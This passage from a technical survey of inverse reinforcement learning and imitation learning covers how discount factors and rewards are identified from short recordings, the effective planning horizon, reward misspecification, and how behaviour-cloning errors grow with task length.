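where D(γ) is the difference in expected future value between the two situations. Since D depends on γ as well, there can be more than one solution. In one of their examples, with three states and two actions, the difference in log-odds is 0.04, and both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 fit. D is about 0.12 for the first and 0.04 for the second, so an expert who cares little about a large difference behaves like one who cares a lot about a small difference. Taking 1/(1 − γ) as a rough measure of how far ahead an expert looks, the same data fit someone who looks 1.5 steps ahead and someone who looks 20 steps ahead.

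Abbring and Daljord prove that the solutions are isolated points, given a mild condition on the data, and that only finitely many lie below any limit less than 1. A further exclusion restriction can eliminate some of them. Experts with more complicated time preferences require more restrictions. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), people give extra weight to the present, which adds a second discount parameter, and identification then requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

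Hao and colleagues use weaker assumptions that economic theory often implies, such as that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability. They applied this assumption to farmers in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For farmers who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, it narrowed the annual discount factor to between 0.681 and 0.848. This range excludes the customary values of 0.9 to 0.99 but is still wide, corresponding to between about three and almost seven years of foresight.

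### Actions that cut off the past

A short recording can be enough if the expert has an action that makes earlier choices irrelevant. Suppose that the operator may sell the machine at step T + 1, which ends the task, and that the buyer pays the same price for a sound machine as for a worn one. Suppose also that the recording runs for one more step. An operator who expects a lot from a sound machine will rarely sell it, and the choice probabilities give the exact difference:

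V(sound) − V(worn) = log[p(sell|worn)/p(sell|sound)]

If the operator sells 74% of worn machines and 0.5% of sound ones, the ratio is 148 and the future benefit is its natural log, 5. If the operator sells both equally often, the benefit is zero. One extra step of choices is therefore enough to account for the whole unrecorded future.

Selling is a terminal action. Arcidiacono and Miller give a firm's exit from an industry as another example. Renewal actions work the same way but don't end the task. After someone replaces a bus engine, the condition of the old engine no longer matters. Terminal and renewal actions are both special cases of finite dependence, which means that two different choices now, each followed by suitable later choices, lead to the same distribution of states after a fixed number ρ of further steps. The later choices don't have to be good ones, because we can also use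 the choice probabilities to calculate how much value a person gives up by committing to them.

The sequences of choices don't even have to be possible. In one of Arcidiacono and Miller's examples, a job seeker gains experience only if an application succeeds. Suppose applications succeed 60% of the time now and 40% of the time next period. To match the experience gained by applying now and staying at home next period, someone who stays at home now would have to apply next period with weight 1.5 and stay at home with weight −0.5. Nobody can act with these weights, but the algebra still works. Whether suitable weights exist depends on the transition probabilities, so researchers can check with a rank test before they estimate any payoffs. *Nonstationary dynamic models with finite dependence* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2019) extends the class of models that need choice probabilities for only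 a few periods ahead, and gives algorithms for finding the sequences of choices.

This requires an assumption about the payoff of the action that cuts off the past. In the example, if a sound machine actually sells for 2 points more than a worn one, the true future benefit is 7 and the estimated payoff of maintaining is 1.8 too high. The data also don't determine the payoffs of the final ρ recorded steps unless the researcher assumes values for some of them. Assumptions about payoffs do make some further predictions possible. According to Arcidiacono and Miller's 2020 article, a researcher can use data from a short panel to predict choices under changed transition probabilities if a single repeated action establishes finite dependence and the researcher knows its payoffs.

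Finite dependence also narrows the possible values of the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord show that, under the version that relies on one repeated action, an exclusion restriction leaves at most ρ possible values. A terminal or renewal action, for which ρ is 1, leaves only one.

### Payoffs that don't change over time

If payoffs and transition probabilities never change and the expert always follows the same rule, the choice probabilities are the same after step T as before it. Short recordings that start in many different states are then enough to recover the whole policy. When the discount factor is known, a closed-form formula from Arcidiacono and Miller gives the payoff of every other action relative to the reference action.

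The inferred reward now depends heavily on the assumption about the reference action. Suppose the operator maintains sound and worn machines equally often, 88% of the time. If skipping maintenance has zero reward in either condition, the formula gives a reward of 2 for maintaining. But a sound machine may yield 5 points more reward per step than a worn one, whether or not the operator maintains it. The future benefit of maintaining is then 5, and its immediate reward is 2.5 lower than that of skipping. Both explanations fit even an endless recording. They differ by a shaping term, and only outside information, such as the factory's sales figures, can distinguish them.

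Arcidiacono and Miller show that constant payoffs can be enough without the stronger requirement of full stationarity, so the transition probabilities or the remaining time may change. In their two-action case, two recorded periods suffice if the transition matrices pass a rank test. Because the payoffs are the same in both periods, any change in behaviour must come from a change in the actions' future value, and this determines the continuation values. The method fails if the payoffs drift, for example because the expert gets tired.

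Cao and colleagues obtain a related result for a task that actually ends at step T. If the reward function does not change over time and the learner knows the reward for the final state, the behaviour can determine the rest of the reward up to an added constant. In a deterministic environment, this works if the robot can stand still in its starting state and T is at least d + 1, where d is the number of moves it takes to reach the farthest state. A warehouse of 20 by 20 squares with the start in a corner would need 39 steps. The result can fail if the robot cannot stand still. A robot that must move at every step alternates between black and white squares, so a bonus on black squares can cancel a penalty on white ones without changing the behaviour.

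The learner still needs many recordings of these 39 steps, because the expert's choices change as the end approaches and the learner needs the choice probabilities at each step. Knowing the final reward is a harder condition to meet. If the recording stops while the expert carries on, the final reward is the continuation value, which the learner doesn't know.

In *Identification and Estimation of Nonstationary Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Chou, Ridder and Shi (2025) handle data that stop early by making an assumption about the shape of the value function at the end of the data. If payoffs are linear in their parameters, they need only two periods of data and no finite dependence or exclusion restriction. Researchers can test a rank condition to see whether the solution is unique. This test doesn't check the assumption about the value function, and Chou and colleagues separately examine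 how much the results change when that assumption is wrong.

### The same expert in several environments

Another option is to change the environment while keeping the expert's reward the same. Suppose the operator gets poor spare parts on some days, and maintenance with them succeeds only half the time. Suppose also that the poor parts don't change the cost of the work or what happens after T + 1. If the share of maintained machines falls from 88% to 44%, the log-odds fall by 2.25. This drop must equal half the discounted future benefit, so the benefit is 5 when γ = 0.9. If the share stays at 88%, the benefit is zero. This uses the same logic as an exclusion restriction, except that the researcher can create the variation on purpose.

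Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the environments and observes an optimal expert in each. They separate three causes of ambiguity. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes only its units, so no experiment can detect the change. A constant reward fits any behaviour, so no experiment can exclude it. Other rewards may fit the behaviour in one environment but not in another.

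Amin and Singh prove that if the learner can set the transition probabilities freely, it needs only a logarithmic number of environments to remove all the ambiguity of this last type. If it must choose environments from a fixed list, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. The theory is strongest when the learner sees the expert's whole policy in each environment, which Amin and Singh acknowledge is often unrealistic. A recorded run shows the policy only in the states it visits.

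For the somewhat random experts that Cao and colleagues assume, demonstrations in two environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. The environments may differ in transition probabilities or in the expert's discount factor, as long as the differences are rich enough to separate current rewards from future ones. If the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies lead to large errors in the reward.

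All of this requires the expert to have the same reward in each place. Someone who drives carefully on a test track because a researcher is watching may have a different reward on the road.

### Short recordings of a moving robot

In control engineering, where inverse reinforcement learning is called inverse optimal control, a fraction of a second of movement can be enough to learn the expert's reward. Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, assume that the expert minimises a cost, which is a negative reward. The cost is a weighted sum of features such as the squared torque at each joint, and the weights stay the same throughout the movement. The learner knows how the robot responds to every input and has to find the weights.

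At each step of an optimal movement, a small change in the input must leave the total cost unchanged to first order. This gives equations that link the weights to the future cost. Jin and colleagues summarise everything after the end of the recording in a costate λ, which specifies how much the remaining cost would change if the robot's final recorded state were slightly different. After they eliminate the costates of the earlier steps, they are left with

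H · (ω, λ) = 0

Here ω contains the r feature weights, λ has one entry for each of the n state variables, and H is the recovery matrix, which the learner computes from the recording. Doubling both ω and λ leaves the equation true, so the recording can determine the weights only up to scale. It does so if H has rank r + n − 1.

The learner can update the matrix as the recording runs and stop once its rank reaches r + n − 1. A robot with m inputs contributes m equations per step, so the recording needs at least (r + n − 1)/m steps, rounded up. If the feature list leaves out something that matters to the expert, the rank will probably rise to r + n, a sign that no set of weights fits. If two different sets of weights explain the whole movement, the rank never reaches r + n − 1, however long the recording is.

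The assumptions about the cost make the unrecorded future much simpler than in the economists' models. Arcidiacono and Miller allow a separate continuation value for every end state, whereas λ has only four unknown numbers for a robot arm with two joints, one for each state variable.

Jin and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones that ignore what happens after the recording ends. They tested the methods on a simple linear system that ran for 100 steps, with true weights of 0.507, 0.845 and 0.169. The earlier methods needed about 25 steps to find these weights when the recording began at step 1, and 60 when it began at step 3. When it began at step 6 or later, the earlier methods settled on 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924 until the data reached the end of the run. The negative weight would reward the system for moving away from its target. The new method found the right weights after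 around 20 steps and depended much less on where the recording began.

They then simulated a two-joint arm that makes a one-second movement in 2,000 steps. The true cost gives a weight of 0.6 to the squared torque at one joint and 0.4 to the other. In theory three steps could be enough, but noise raises the number:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Average steps needed | Average error in the weights |
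|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 65 | 0.18% |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.17% |
| 0.001 | 289 | 0.10% |

The error doesn't grow with the noise because the algorithm keeps collecting data until the rank is clear. Irrelevant features also lengthen the recording needed. At the middle noise level, adding four of them raised the average to 414 steps, still only about a fifth of the movement, with an error of 0.32%. But the simulated expert minimises exactly the type of cost that the method assumes, and the learner has a perfect model of the arm. Neither condition would hold exactly with a human expert.

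Several pieces of a recording may together determine the reward weights even when no single piece is long enough to do so. *Learning Objective Functions Incrementally by Inverse Optimal Control* (Liang, Jin and Mou, 2020) gives each piece its own unknown costate and then eliminates it, leaving equations for the shared weights. On a 100-step movement of a simulated arm, steps 1 to 4 alone gave one feature a weight of 325 instead of 1. Adding steps 10 to 13 produced all five weights correctly. The pieces also have to contain enough movement. Pieces from the last ten steps were mostly useless because the arm had almost come to rest and its states and inputs were close to zero.

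## Planning over a shorter horizon when demonstrations are scarce

Demonstrations don't record the expert's discount factor, so the learner's designer has to choose one. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) found that a learner with few demonstrations often copies the expert better with a discount factor lower than the expert's, even when the expert's is known. The learner uses this effective discount factor γ̂ both to infer the reward and to plan with that reward. In their tests on small grids, the expert planned with γ₀ = 0.99, and learners with a well-chosen lower value picked the wrong action in fewer squares than learners that used 0.99.

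Engineers had shortened horizons before, mostly to save computation. In *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022) match the expert over a few steps at a time, so their method falls between behaviour cloning and methods that match whole runs. They accepted a suboptimal solution in order to handle larger problems. The 2025 article argues that a short horizon can improve the solution itself because it reduces overfitting, in which a learner fits chance patterns in a small dataset and then does badly in states outside it.

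### Feasible rewards and possible policies

The analysis assumes an optimal, deterministic expert. The learner knows the transition probabilities and has N recorded state-action pairs, but doesn't know the expert's reward R₀ or discount factor γ₀.

The feasible reward set contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal for some discount factor. Each member has the form

R̂(s, a) = V(s) − γ̂ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a)

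where V can be any function of the state. The penalty ζ is zero for the expert's action and zero or more for every other action, and it measures how much value the other action would lose. The terms in V are the same freedom that Cao and colleagues found. A learner with few samples has to use an estimate of the expert's policy instead of the real one, so its feasible set may differ from the true one.

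To measure overfitting, Xu and colleagues count policies. They fix one favourite action in each state and consider only rewards that pay more for the favourite than for any other action there. The policy class Π_γ contains every policy that is optimal for at least one of these rewards when the discount factor is γ. Their nesting theorem states that

if γ < γ′, then Π_γ ⊆ Π_γ′

At γ = 0 the class contains one policy, which always takes the favourite action. As γ approaches 1, the class can grow to at least (|A| − 1)^(|S|−1) · |S| policies, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 100 states and nine actions, that is about 10⁹¹. A learner choosing among so many policies can easily find one that happens to fit a few recorded actions.

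The theorem is correct, but the class reaches its full size as soon as γ is above zero and then stops growing. This is because the definition specifies which action has the highest immediate reward, but not by how much. Suppose the favourite action at a junction gives only 0.001 more reward than turning right, but turning right leads to a square worth 1 point more. Turning right is then better even with γ = 0.01. More generally, suppose a policy is optimal for some reward at γ, with value function V. Multiplying V by γ/γ′ and adding the resulting change in each state's value to that state's rewards makes the same policy optimal at γ′. This leaves the favourite actions unchanged and works whether γ′ is larger or smaller than γ. A definition that also required a minimum advantage for the favourite action could make the class grow with γ.

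### The bound on the loss

The loss is the most value that the learner's policy gives up, from any starting state, compared with the expert's. Xu and colleagues score both policies with R₀ and γ₀, so a learner that plans over a short horizon still has to do well on the expert's long-run objective. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

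loss ≤ 2Rmax/(1 − γ̂)² · √(log(|S||Π_γ̂|/2δ)/2N) + Rmax · (γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

The first term covers errors in the inferred reward. It shrinks as the number of samples N grows, and it rises with γ̂ because the same error accumulates over more steps when the horizon is longer.

The second term is the price of planning with the wrong discount factor. Scoring a policy with γ₀ instead of γ̂ raises the weight of the reward at step t from γ̂ᵗ to γ₀ᵗ, and summing the differences gives

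Rmax · [1/(1 − γ₀) − 1/(1 − γ̂)]

For γ₀ = 0.99, γ̂ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, this worst case is 100 − 10 = 90, out of a possible loss of 100. If every step earned 1 point whatever the robot did, the two scores would differ by 90 points, even though the robot would do equally well with any discount factor. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, look for properties of rewards and transitions that limit the loss when the planner has an accurate model.

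The table shows the bound for 100 states, nine actions and δ = 5%. It uses one policy at γ̂ = 0 and the maximum possible number, 9¹⁰⁰, at every other value of γ̂.

| γ̂ | Second term | Bound, 50 samples | Bound, 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 110 | 98.1 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 391 | 92.1 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 1,284 | 88.5 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 7,577 | 103 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 30,108 | 213 |

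With a million samples, the bound is lowest at an intermediate value, near 0.96, which is the trade-off Xu and colleagues describe. With 50 samples, it is lowest at zero, where it guarantees only that the learner will lose at most 99.5 points out of 100.

Even the million-sample figure is extremely loose. The proof assumes that the recorded states are drawn independently and uniformly from the whole state space. Under that assumption, 1,000 samples have only about a 0.4% chance of missing any of the 100 states, so the learner would almost certainly know the expert's entire policy. Yet the bound still allows a loss of 88 points after a million samples. Real recordings rarely sample the states this evenly. The theory therefore addresses a shortage of demonstrations, but not states that the expert always avoids.

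### A gap in the proof

One step of the proof does not follow from the step before it. The theorem about reward errors bounds the penalty ζ by Rmax/(1 − γ₀), because the penalties describe an expert who plans with γ₀. The next section of the article instead uses Rmax/(1 − γ̂), a smaller bound that the theorem does not justify. Because γ̂ is below γ₀, the difference can be large. With Rmax = 1, γ₀ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, the bound is 10 instead of 100.

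Restoring the larger number changes the multiplier in the first term from 2Rmax/(1 − γ̂)² to 2Rmax/((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ₀)). With a million samples, the bound rises from 99 at γ̂ = 0 to 111 at 0.9 and 213 at 0.99, and the dip near 0.96 disappears. In this example, the corrected bound is lowest at γ̂ = 0 for fewer than about 4.6 million samples and at γ̂ = γ₀ for more. It still supports a shorter horizon when data are scarce, but only where it guarantees almost nothing, and it never supports an intermediate one. An intermediate optimum could return if the policy class did grow with γ̂.

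The theorem guarantees only that some reward in the estimated feasible set is close to R₀. This is true even with a single sample, because a faultless expert's recorded choices are always consistent with R₀. The theorem does not show that an algorithm will choose a good reward from the set, which is the hard part. The dependence on N is also doubtful. The error threshold derived in the appendix of Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu's preprint of the same title (2023) grows with √N, whereas the one in the main text shrinks with √N. In the appendix, a single sample can completely change the estimated action in a state, which is a much bigger effect than shifting an average by 1/N.

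The argument is sounder in a related setting. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) study a planner that knows the reward but has to estimate the transition probabilities from n samples of each action in each state. Their bound has almost the same two terms. The factor 1/(1 − γ̂)² is justified in this setting because the uncertain quantity is a value computed with γ̂. The policy class also grows with γ̂, because the reward is fixed and only the transitions vary, so when γ̂ is small, later rewards can't outweigh a large difference in immediate reward. They remark that if the reward could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every discount factor.

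In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short runs of random behaviour. The best discount factor was on average well below the true 0.99 and increased with the amount of data. They found a similar pattern in a planner that had an accurate model but could simulate only a limited number of runs before each move. Its best planning depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

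### Tests on small grids

With the proof in this state, the case for a shorter horizon in inverse reinforcement learning rests mainly on experiments. Xu and colleagues used four types of task, with ten randomly generated environments of each:

| Task | Grid | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 at ten objects, depending on their outer colour |
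| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1, 0 or −1, depending on the distance to objects of each colour |

The robot has nine actions available in every square, and it moves at random 10% of the time. Xu and colleagues adapted two standard algorithms. The first finds a reward by linear programming and uses a discount factor. The second, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, uses a fixed number of steps, and the true horizon is 20. The score is the number of squares in which the learner's action differs from the expert's.

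They used cross-validation to choose γ̂ without knowing γ₀. They set aside 20% of the recorded pairs, drew 20 discount factors at random between 0 and γ₀, and inferred a reward with each one from the remaining 80%. They kept the discount factor whose policy made the fewest errors on the pairs set aside. Their search range did depend on γ₀, but someone who didn't know γ₀ could search up to 1 instead.

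For both algorithms and all four tasks, the best γ̂ was below the expert's own discount factor. With little data, the number of errors fell at first as γ̂ rose, then climbed sharply. Cross-validation did almost as well as an oracle that learned from all the recorded pairs and chose γ̂ by checking the expert's action in every square. Jiang and colleagues also found cross-validation effective, but warned that it can be biased when the planner tests a policy in a model estimated from a small validation set. Xu and colleagues avoid that bias by comparing actions directly.

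As the amount of data grew, the best γ̂ started high, dropped steeply and then rose slowly. The bound predicts only the rise, because more data shrink its first term and leave the second unchanged. Xu and colleagues explain the high starting value by arguing that when the learner has seen only a handful of squares, a long horizon lets it extrapolate sensible actions to neighbouring squares, and its estimate of the expert is so poor that overfitting hardly matters. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

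The selected γ̂ is not an estimate of the expert's patience, because it changed with the size of the dataset while the expert's discount factor stayed at 0.99.

Some design choices may have made short horizons look better than they would in practice. For the maximum-entropy method, Xu and colleagues recorded new demonstrations for each horizon, keeping the total number of recorded states the same. A budget of 100 states allows five demonstrations at a horizon of 20 but twenty at a horizon of 5, each from a new random starting square, so the shorter demonstrations cover the grid more evenly. They did this because cutting up a fixed set of long demonstrations would under-represent the final states, but an engineer who already has the demonstrations can't collect them this way.

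The experiments with the linear-programming method omitted the original algorithm's penalty on large rewards so that it would not obscure the effect of the horizon. Such penalties are another common way to limit overfitting, so the experiments don't show whether a shorter horizon still helps a learner that keeps the penalty.

### Copying the choices or learning the goal

A critic could object that a short horizon copies the recorded choices better because it gives up on the goal behind them. Suppose a single charger gives the robot 1 point for every step it spends there. With γ₀ = 0.99 and no random moves, the charger's square is worth 100 points to the expert, a square nine moves away 91.4 and a square ten moves away 90.4. A learner that looks only one step ahead can reproduce the expert perfectly by using these values as its rewards, since it then steps onto the neighbouring square with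 the highest value. But if someone moves the charger, this learner will still head for the old location, while one that had inferred "1 point at the charger" could plan a new route.

Using γ̂ = 0.99 doesn't guarantee the better result, because the feasible set contains misleading rewards at every discount factor. But a very short horizon can rule out the simple reward. A robot that looks one step ahead has no reason to approach a charger ten moves away unless the squares in between also have rewards.

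The experiments can't settle this, because Xu and colleagues test each learner in the environment where the expert acted. Cross-validation has the same limitation, since the held-out pairs come from that environment too. The gridworld tasks also put short horizons at little disadvantage. All the goals give the same reward and the expert heads for the nearest one, so a planner with the true reward would make nearly the same choices at γ = 0.9 as at γ = 0.99. The choices would differ if the robot had to choose between 1 point now and 5 points in 30 steps, because the later reward is worth 3.7 points now at γ = 0.99 but only 0.21 at γ = 0.9.

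Counting the squares where a robot disagrees with the expert doesn't measure how much those disagreements matter. A robot may never reach its goal because it turns back at a single square in a narrow corridor. Another may disagree with the expert in twenty squares but reach the goal just as quickly, because it takes a different route of the same length.

The objection is stronger for anyone who wants to know what the expert values. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that inference with a slightly wrong discount factor isn't guaranteed to give a reward with similar optimal policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper, had supposed that it would. However close the two discount factors are, the inferred reward can be nearly orthogonal to the true one, meaning that they have almost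 nothing in common after removing differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. This holds in any environment where actions make a difference.

Reward shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner assumes γ̂ = 0.98 and infers a reward that includes 980 points for driving onto the charger and −1,000 for driving off at the next step. At γ̂ = 0.98, the penalty is discounted to −980, so the two cancel and don't affect the learner's behaviour. At the expert's discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is discounted to −990, so each visit loses 10 points. If the real rewards are around 1 point, a robot that plans with the inferred reward and γ = 0.99 will avoid the charger.

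This doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' finding, because they always plan with the discount factor they used to infer the reward. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish imitation, where the inferred reward only has to help the learner copy the expert, from learning the expert's preferences, where the reward itself has to be right. They add that restricting the set of allowed rewards might exclude the worst cases, provided the true reward stays in the set. An engineer who lowers γ̂ to copy a patrol in the same warehouse should therefore store the reward and γ̂ together, and infer the reward again before planning with a longer horizon or for a different floor plan.

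## How copying errors grow with the length of the task

A learner that copies recorded actions doesn't need the expert's reward or discount factor, but it has trouble with long tasks. If it picks the wrong action in one state out of a thousand, it will usually get through ten steps without a mistake but rarely through several thousand, and a single mistake can spoil every step that follows. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from behaviour cloning can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that, under different assumptions, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the length at all. The two results differ mainly in what they hold fixed as the task gets longer.

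### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task lasts H steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε be the learner's error rate, which is the probability that it disagrees with the expert in the states the expert visits, averaged over the H steps. With J for the expected total cost, the theorem, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) give it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is

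J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + εH²

The proof looks at the learner's first mistake. Until then, the learner has taken the expert's actions and so has visited the expert's states. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate at that step. Afterwards the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, where ε says nothing about its behaviour, so the proof assumes the worst and charges it 1 for each of the H − t + 1 steps from the mistake onwards. Adding up gives

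extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ(H − t + 1) ≤ H · Σₜ εₜ = εH²

One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a mistake and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the extra cost is this large. The learner's cost is (1 − εH) · J(expert) + εH². The same thing happens to a patrol robot at a fork. Turning left leads to the patrol route, which costs nothing, and turning right leads to a dead end, where every step costs 1. The expert always turns left. The learner copies the expert perfectly on the route but turns right at the fork with probability εH. Its error rate averaged over H steps is only ε, because it makes no other mistakes in the expert's states, but a wrong turn adds a cost of 1 at every step of the run, so its expected cost is εH².

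The table uses ε = 0.001. For comparison, it includes a learner with a 0.1% chance of entering a dead end at each step, and one whose mistakes each affect only a single step.

| H | Chance of a wrong turn at the fork | Cost, fork | Cost, dead end possible at every step | Cost, one step per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

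At first, making the task ten times longer multiplies the cost by about a hundred in both dead-end cases. The growth slows once the learner is likely to get lost, because the cost can't exceed H. In an older example by Kääriäinen, cited by Ross and colleagues, each slip makes all later predictions wrong until another slip happens to correct them. For ε = 0.001, the formula for this example gives 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps and 284 over 1,000. If the expert could always recover from a mistake at little cost, and the learner had the same low error rate in the states it reaches itself, the cost would grow only in proportion to H.

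### What any learner must lose in a tabular problem

The fork shows how much reward a learner can lose at a given error rate, but not why it would have that error rate. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out that on Ross and Bagnell's own example, behaviour cloning makes no mistakes after one demonstration. At the fork, a single recording likewise shows the left turn and the route beyond it. The researchers therefore asked how much reward every learner must lose, in the worst case, after watching N demonstrations.

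Their problem is tabular, meaning that there is a finite list of states and the learner can't infer anything about one state from another. The expert may also use a different rule at each step. Rewards are between 0 and 1 per step. For any learner, there is a problem of this kind in which the expected loss is at least on the order of

min{H, |S|H²/N}

where |S| is the number of states. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. A version that copies the recorded action frequencies does nearly as well when the expert acts randomly.

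The upper bound follows from the quadratic theorem. The learner copies the expert exactly in any state that some recording visits at the same step. The expert is in any other state with probability at most 4|S|/(9N) on average. The same bound holds for ε, and multiplying it by H² gives the result.

To prove the lower bound, Rajaraman and colleagues built a world with many rare states. For example, it could have 100 rare states with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, one common state with the remaining 99%, and a dead end. After each correct action, the robot jumps to a new state drawn from these probabilities. After a wrong action, it moves to the dead end, where it stays forever and earns nothing.

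With 9,999 demonstrations, there is a 37% chance that a given rare state never appears at a given step. At each step, the robot therefore has a 0.37% chance of being in a state it has no example for. If there are two actions, it then guesses wrong half the time. On average, it loses 0.1 points out of 10 in a ten-step task, almost 9 out of 100 in a hundred-step task and about 543 out of 1,000 in a thousand-step task.

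The quadratic term depends on several features of this world. The robot gets a reward at every step, so a long run puts more reward at risk. The dead end makes a mistake permanent. A new state is drawn after each action, so the robot keeps encountering rare states. The expert may also change rules between steps, so seeing what it does in a state at step 3 doesn't show the robot what to do in the same state at step 4.

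The problem becomes easy if we change only the last of these features and have the expert use the same rule throughout. The 9,999 recordings of 100 steps then contain about a million examples of that rule. Each rare state appears about 100 times, and the chance that a given one is missing is less than 1 in 10⁴³. The dead end still exists, but the robot is very unlikely to enter it.

Knowing the transition probabilities also helps. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for this case, MIMIC-MD, divides the recordings into two halves. It copies the expert in every state that the first half covers. For the other states, it chooses actions so that its runs through them visit each state and action about as often as the runs through them in the second half do. With a deterministic expert, the loss is then at most on the order of |S|H^(3/2)/N. They also proved that no algorithm can get below |S|H/N,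 so the loss still depends on length even with a perfect model. In the world with the rare states, by contrast, letting the learner question the expert during its own runs doesn't improve the worst case, because a robot in the dead end can't learn anything more about the other states.

### Counting recordings instead of steps

Foster, Block and Misra study policy classes of any kind, including neural networks. They assume that the class Π contains the expert's policy and that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and some number R. The learner minimises the log loss, the sum of −log π(a|s) over all recorded steps.

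The probability of a whole run is the product of its action probabilities and its transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on the policy. Minimising the summed log loss therefore picks the policy that makes the complete recordings most likely. Each recording counts as one example of a run, however many steps it has.

The proof measures how far apart two distributions P and Q over runs are with the squared Hellinger distance:

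D² = ∫ (√P − √Q)²

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. A short version of the argument has two parts.

The first part shows that the learner's runs resemble the expert's. Take any policy in the class and compare how likely a recording is under this policy and under the expert's. The square root of that likelihood ratio has an expected value of 1 − D²/2. Over n independent recordings, the expected product of the square roots is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nD²/2). A policy with a large D² is therefore very unlikely to explain all the recordings as well as the expert's own policy does. But the policy with the lowest log loss always explains them at least that well. Allowing for all |Π| candidates, this gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

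D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

The second part turns this distance into a loss of reward. Suppose the expert is deterministic, and let w be the probability that the learner would repeat all of the expert's actions along a particular expert run. The probability p that the learner departs from the expert somewhere in a run is the average of 1 − w, while D² is the average of 2(1 − √w). Since 1 − w is never more than 2(1 − √w), p is at most D². A run that departs from the expert loses at most R, so

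loss ≤ R · p ≤ 2R · log(|Π|/δ)/n

The bound doesn't depend on the horizon H. With a million candidate policies, δ = 5% and R = 1, about 3,400 recordings guarantee a loss of at most 0.01, whether the task has 100 steps or 100,000. If the expert acts randomly, the loss is bounded by R · D instead of R · D², and the same guarantee takes about 336,000 recordings, because slight differences in how often actions are chosen are harder to detect than a clear disagreement.

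Length can still enter through R and the size of the policy class. If each step can earn up to 1 point, R is H. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step and there are K candidates for each rule, the class has Kᴴ members, and its logarithm is H · log K. Leaving out constants, the cases for a deterministic expert are:

| | Total reward at most 1 | Up to 1 point at every step |
|---|---|---|
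| One rule for all steps | log K / n | H · log K / n |
| A separate rule for each step | H · log K / n | H² · log K / n |

The first column fits a task such as a mathematics problem, where the answer is right or wrong however long the working is. The second fits a walking robot that earns a point for each step it stays upright. But the two columns are the same when expressed as a share of the maximum reward. Only sharing a rule across steps removes the dependence on H.

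### Why the two results agree

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, by Rajaraman and colleagues, addresses the hardest of the four cases, in the bottom right cell. With |S| states and A actions, there are A^|S| deterministic rules for each step, so log K is |S| · log A. The bound becomes |S|H² · log A / n, which matches the paper's bound except for a factor of log A. Foster and colleagues' horizon-free result applies to the easiest case.

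In the tabular case, a learner needs at least on the order of |S|H²/Δ demonstrations to score within Δ points of a deterministic expert, according to the summary in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025). Foster and colleagues' lower bounds are H/Δ for deterministic experts and 1/Δ² for stochastic ones.

Ross and Bagnell's theorem is also correct, but it fixes the error rate per step, ε, while the log-loss argument limits p, the chance of any mistake during a run. At the fork, p is εH, so the cost εH² equals pH. With the same number of recordings, the guarantee on p doesn't change as the task gets longer. If p is 1%, the learner's ε is 0.001 for ten steps and 0.00001 for a thousand. Its expected cost rises from 0.1 to 10, which is 1% of the maximum in both cases.

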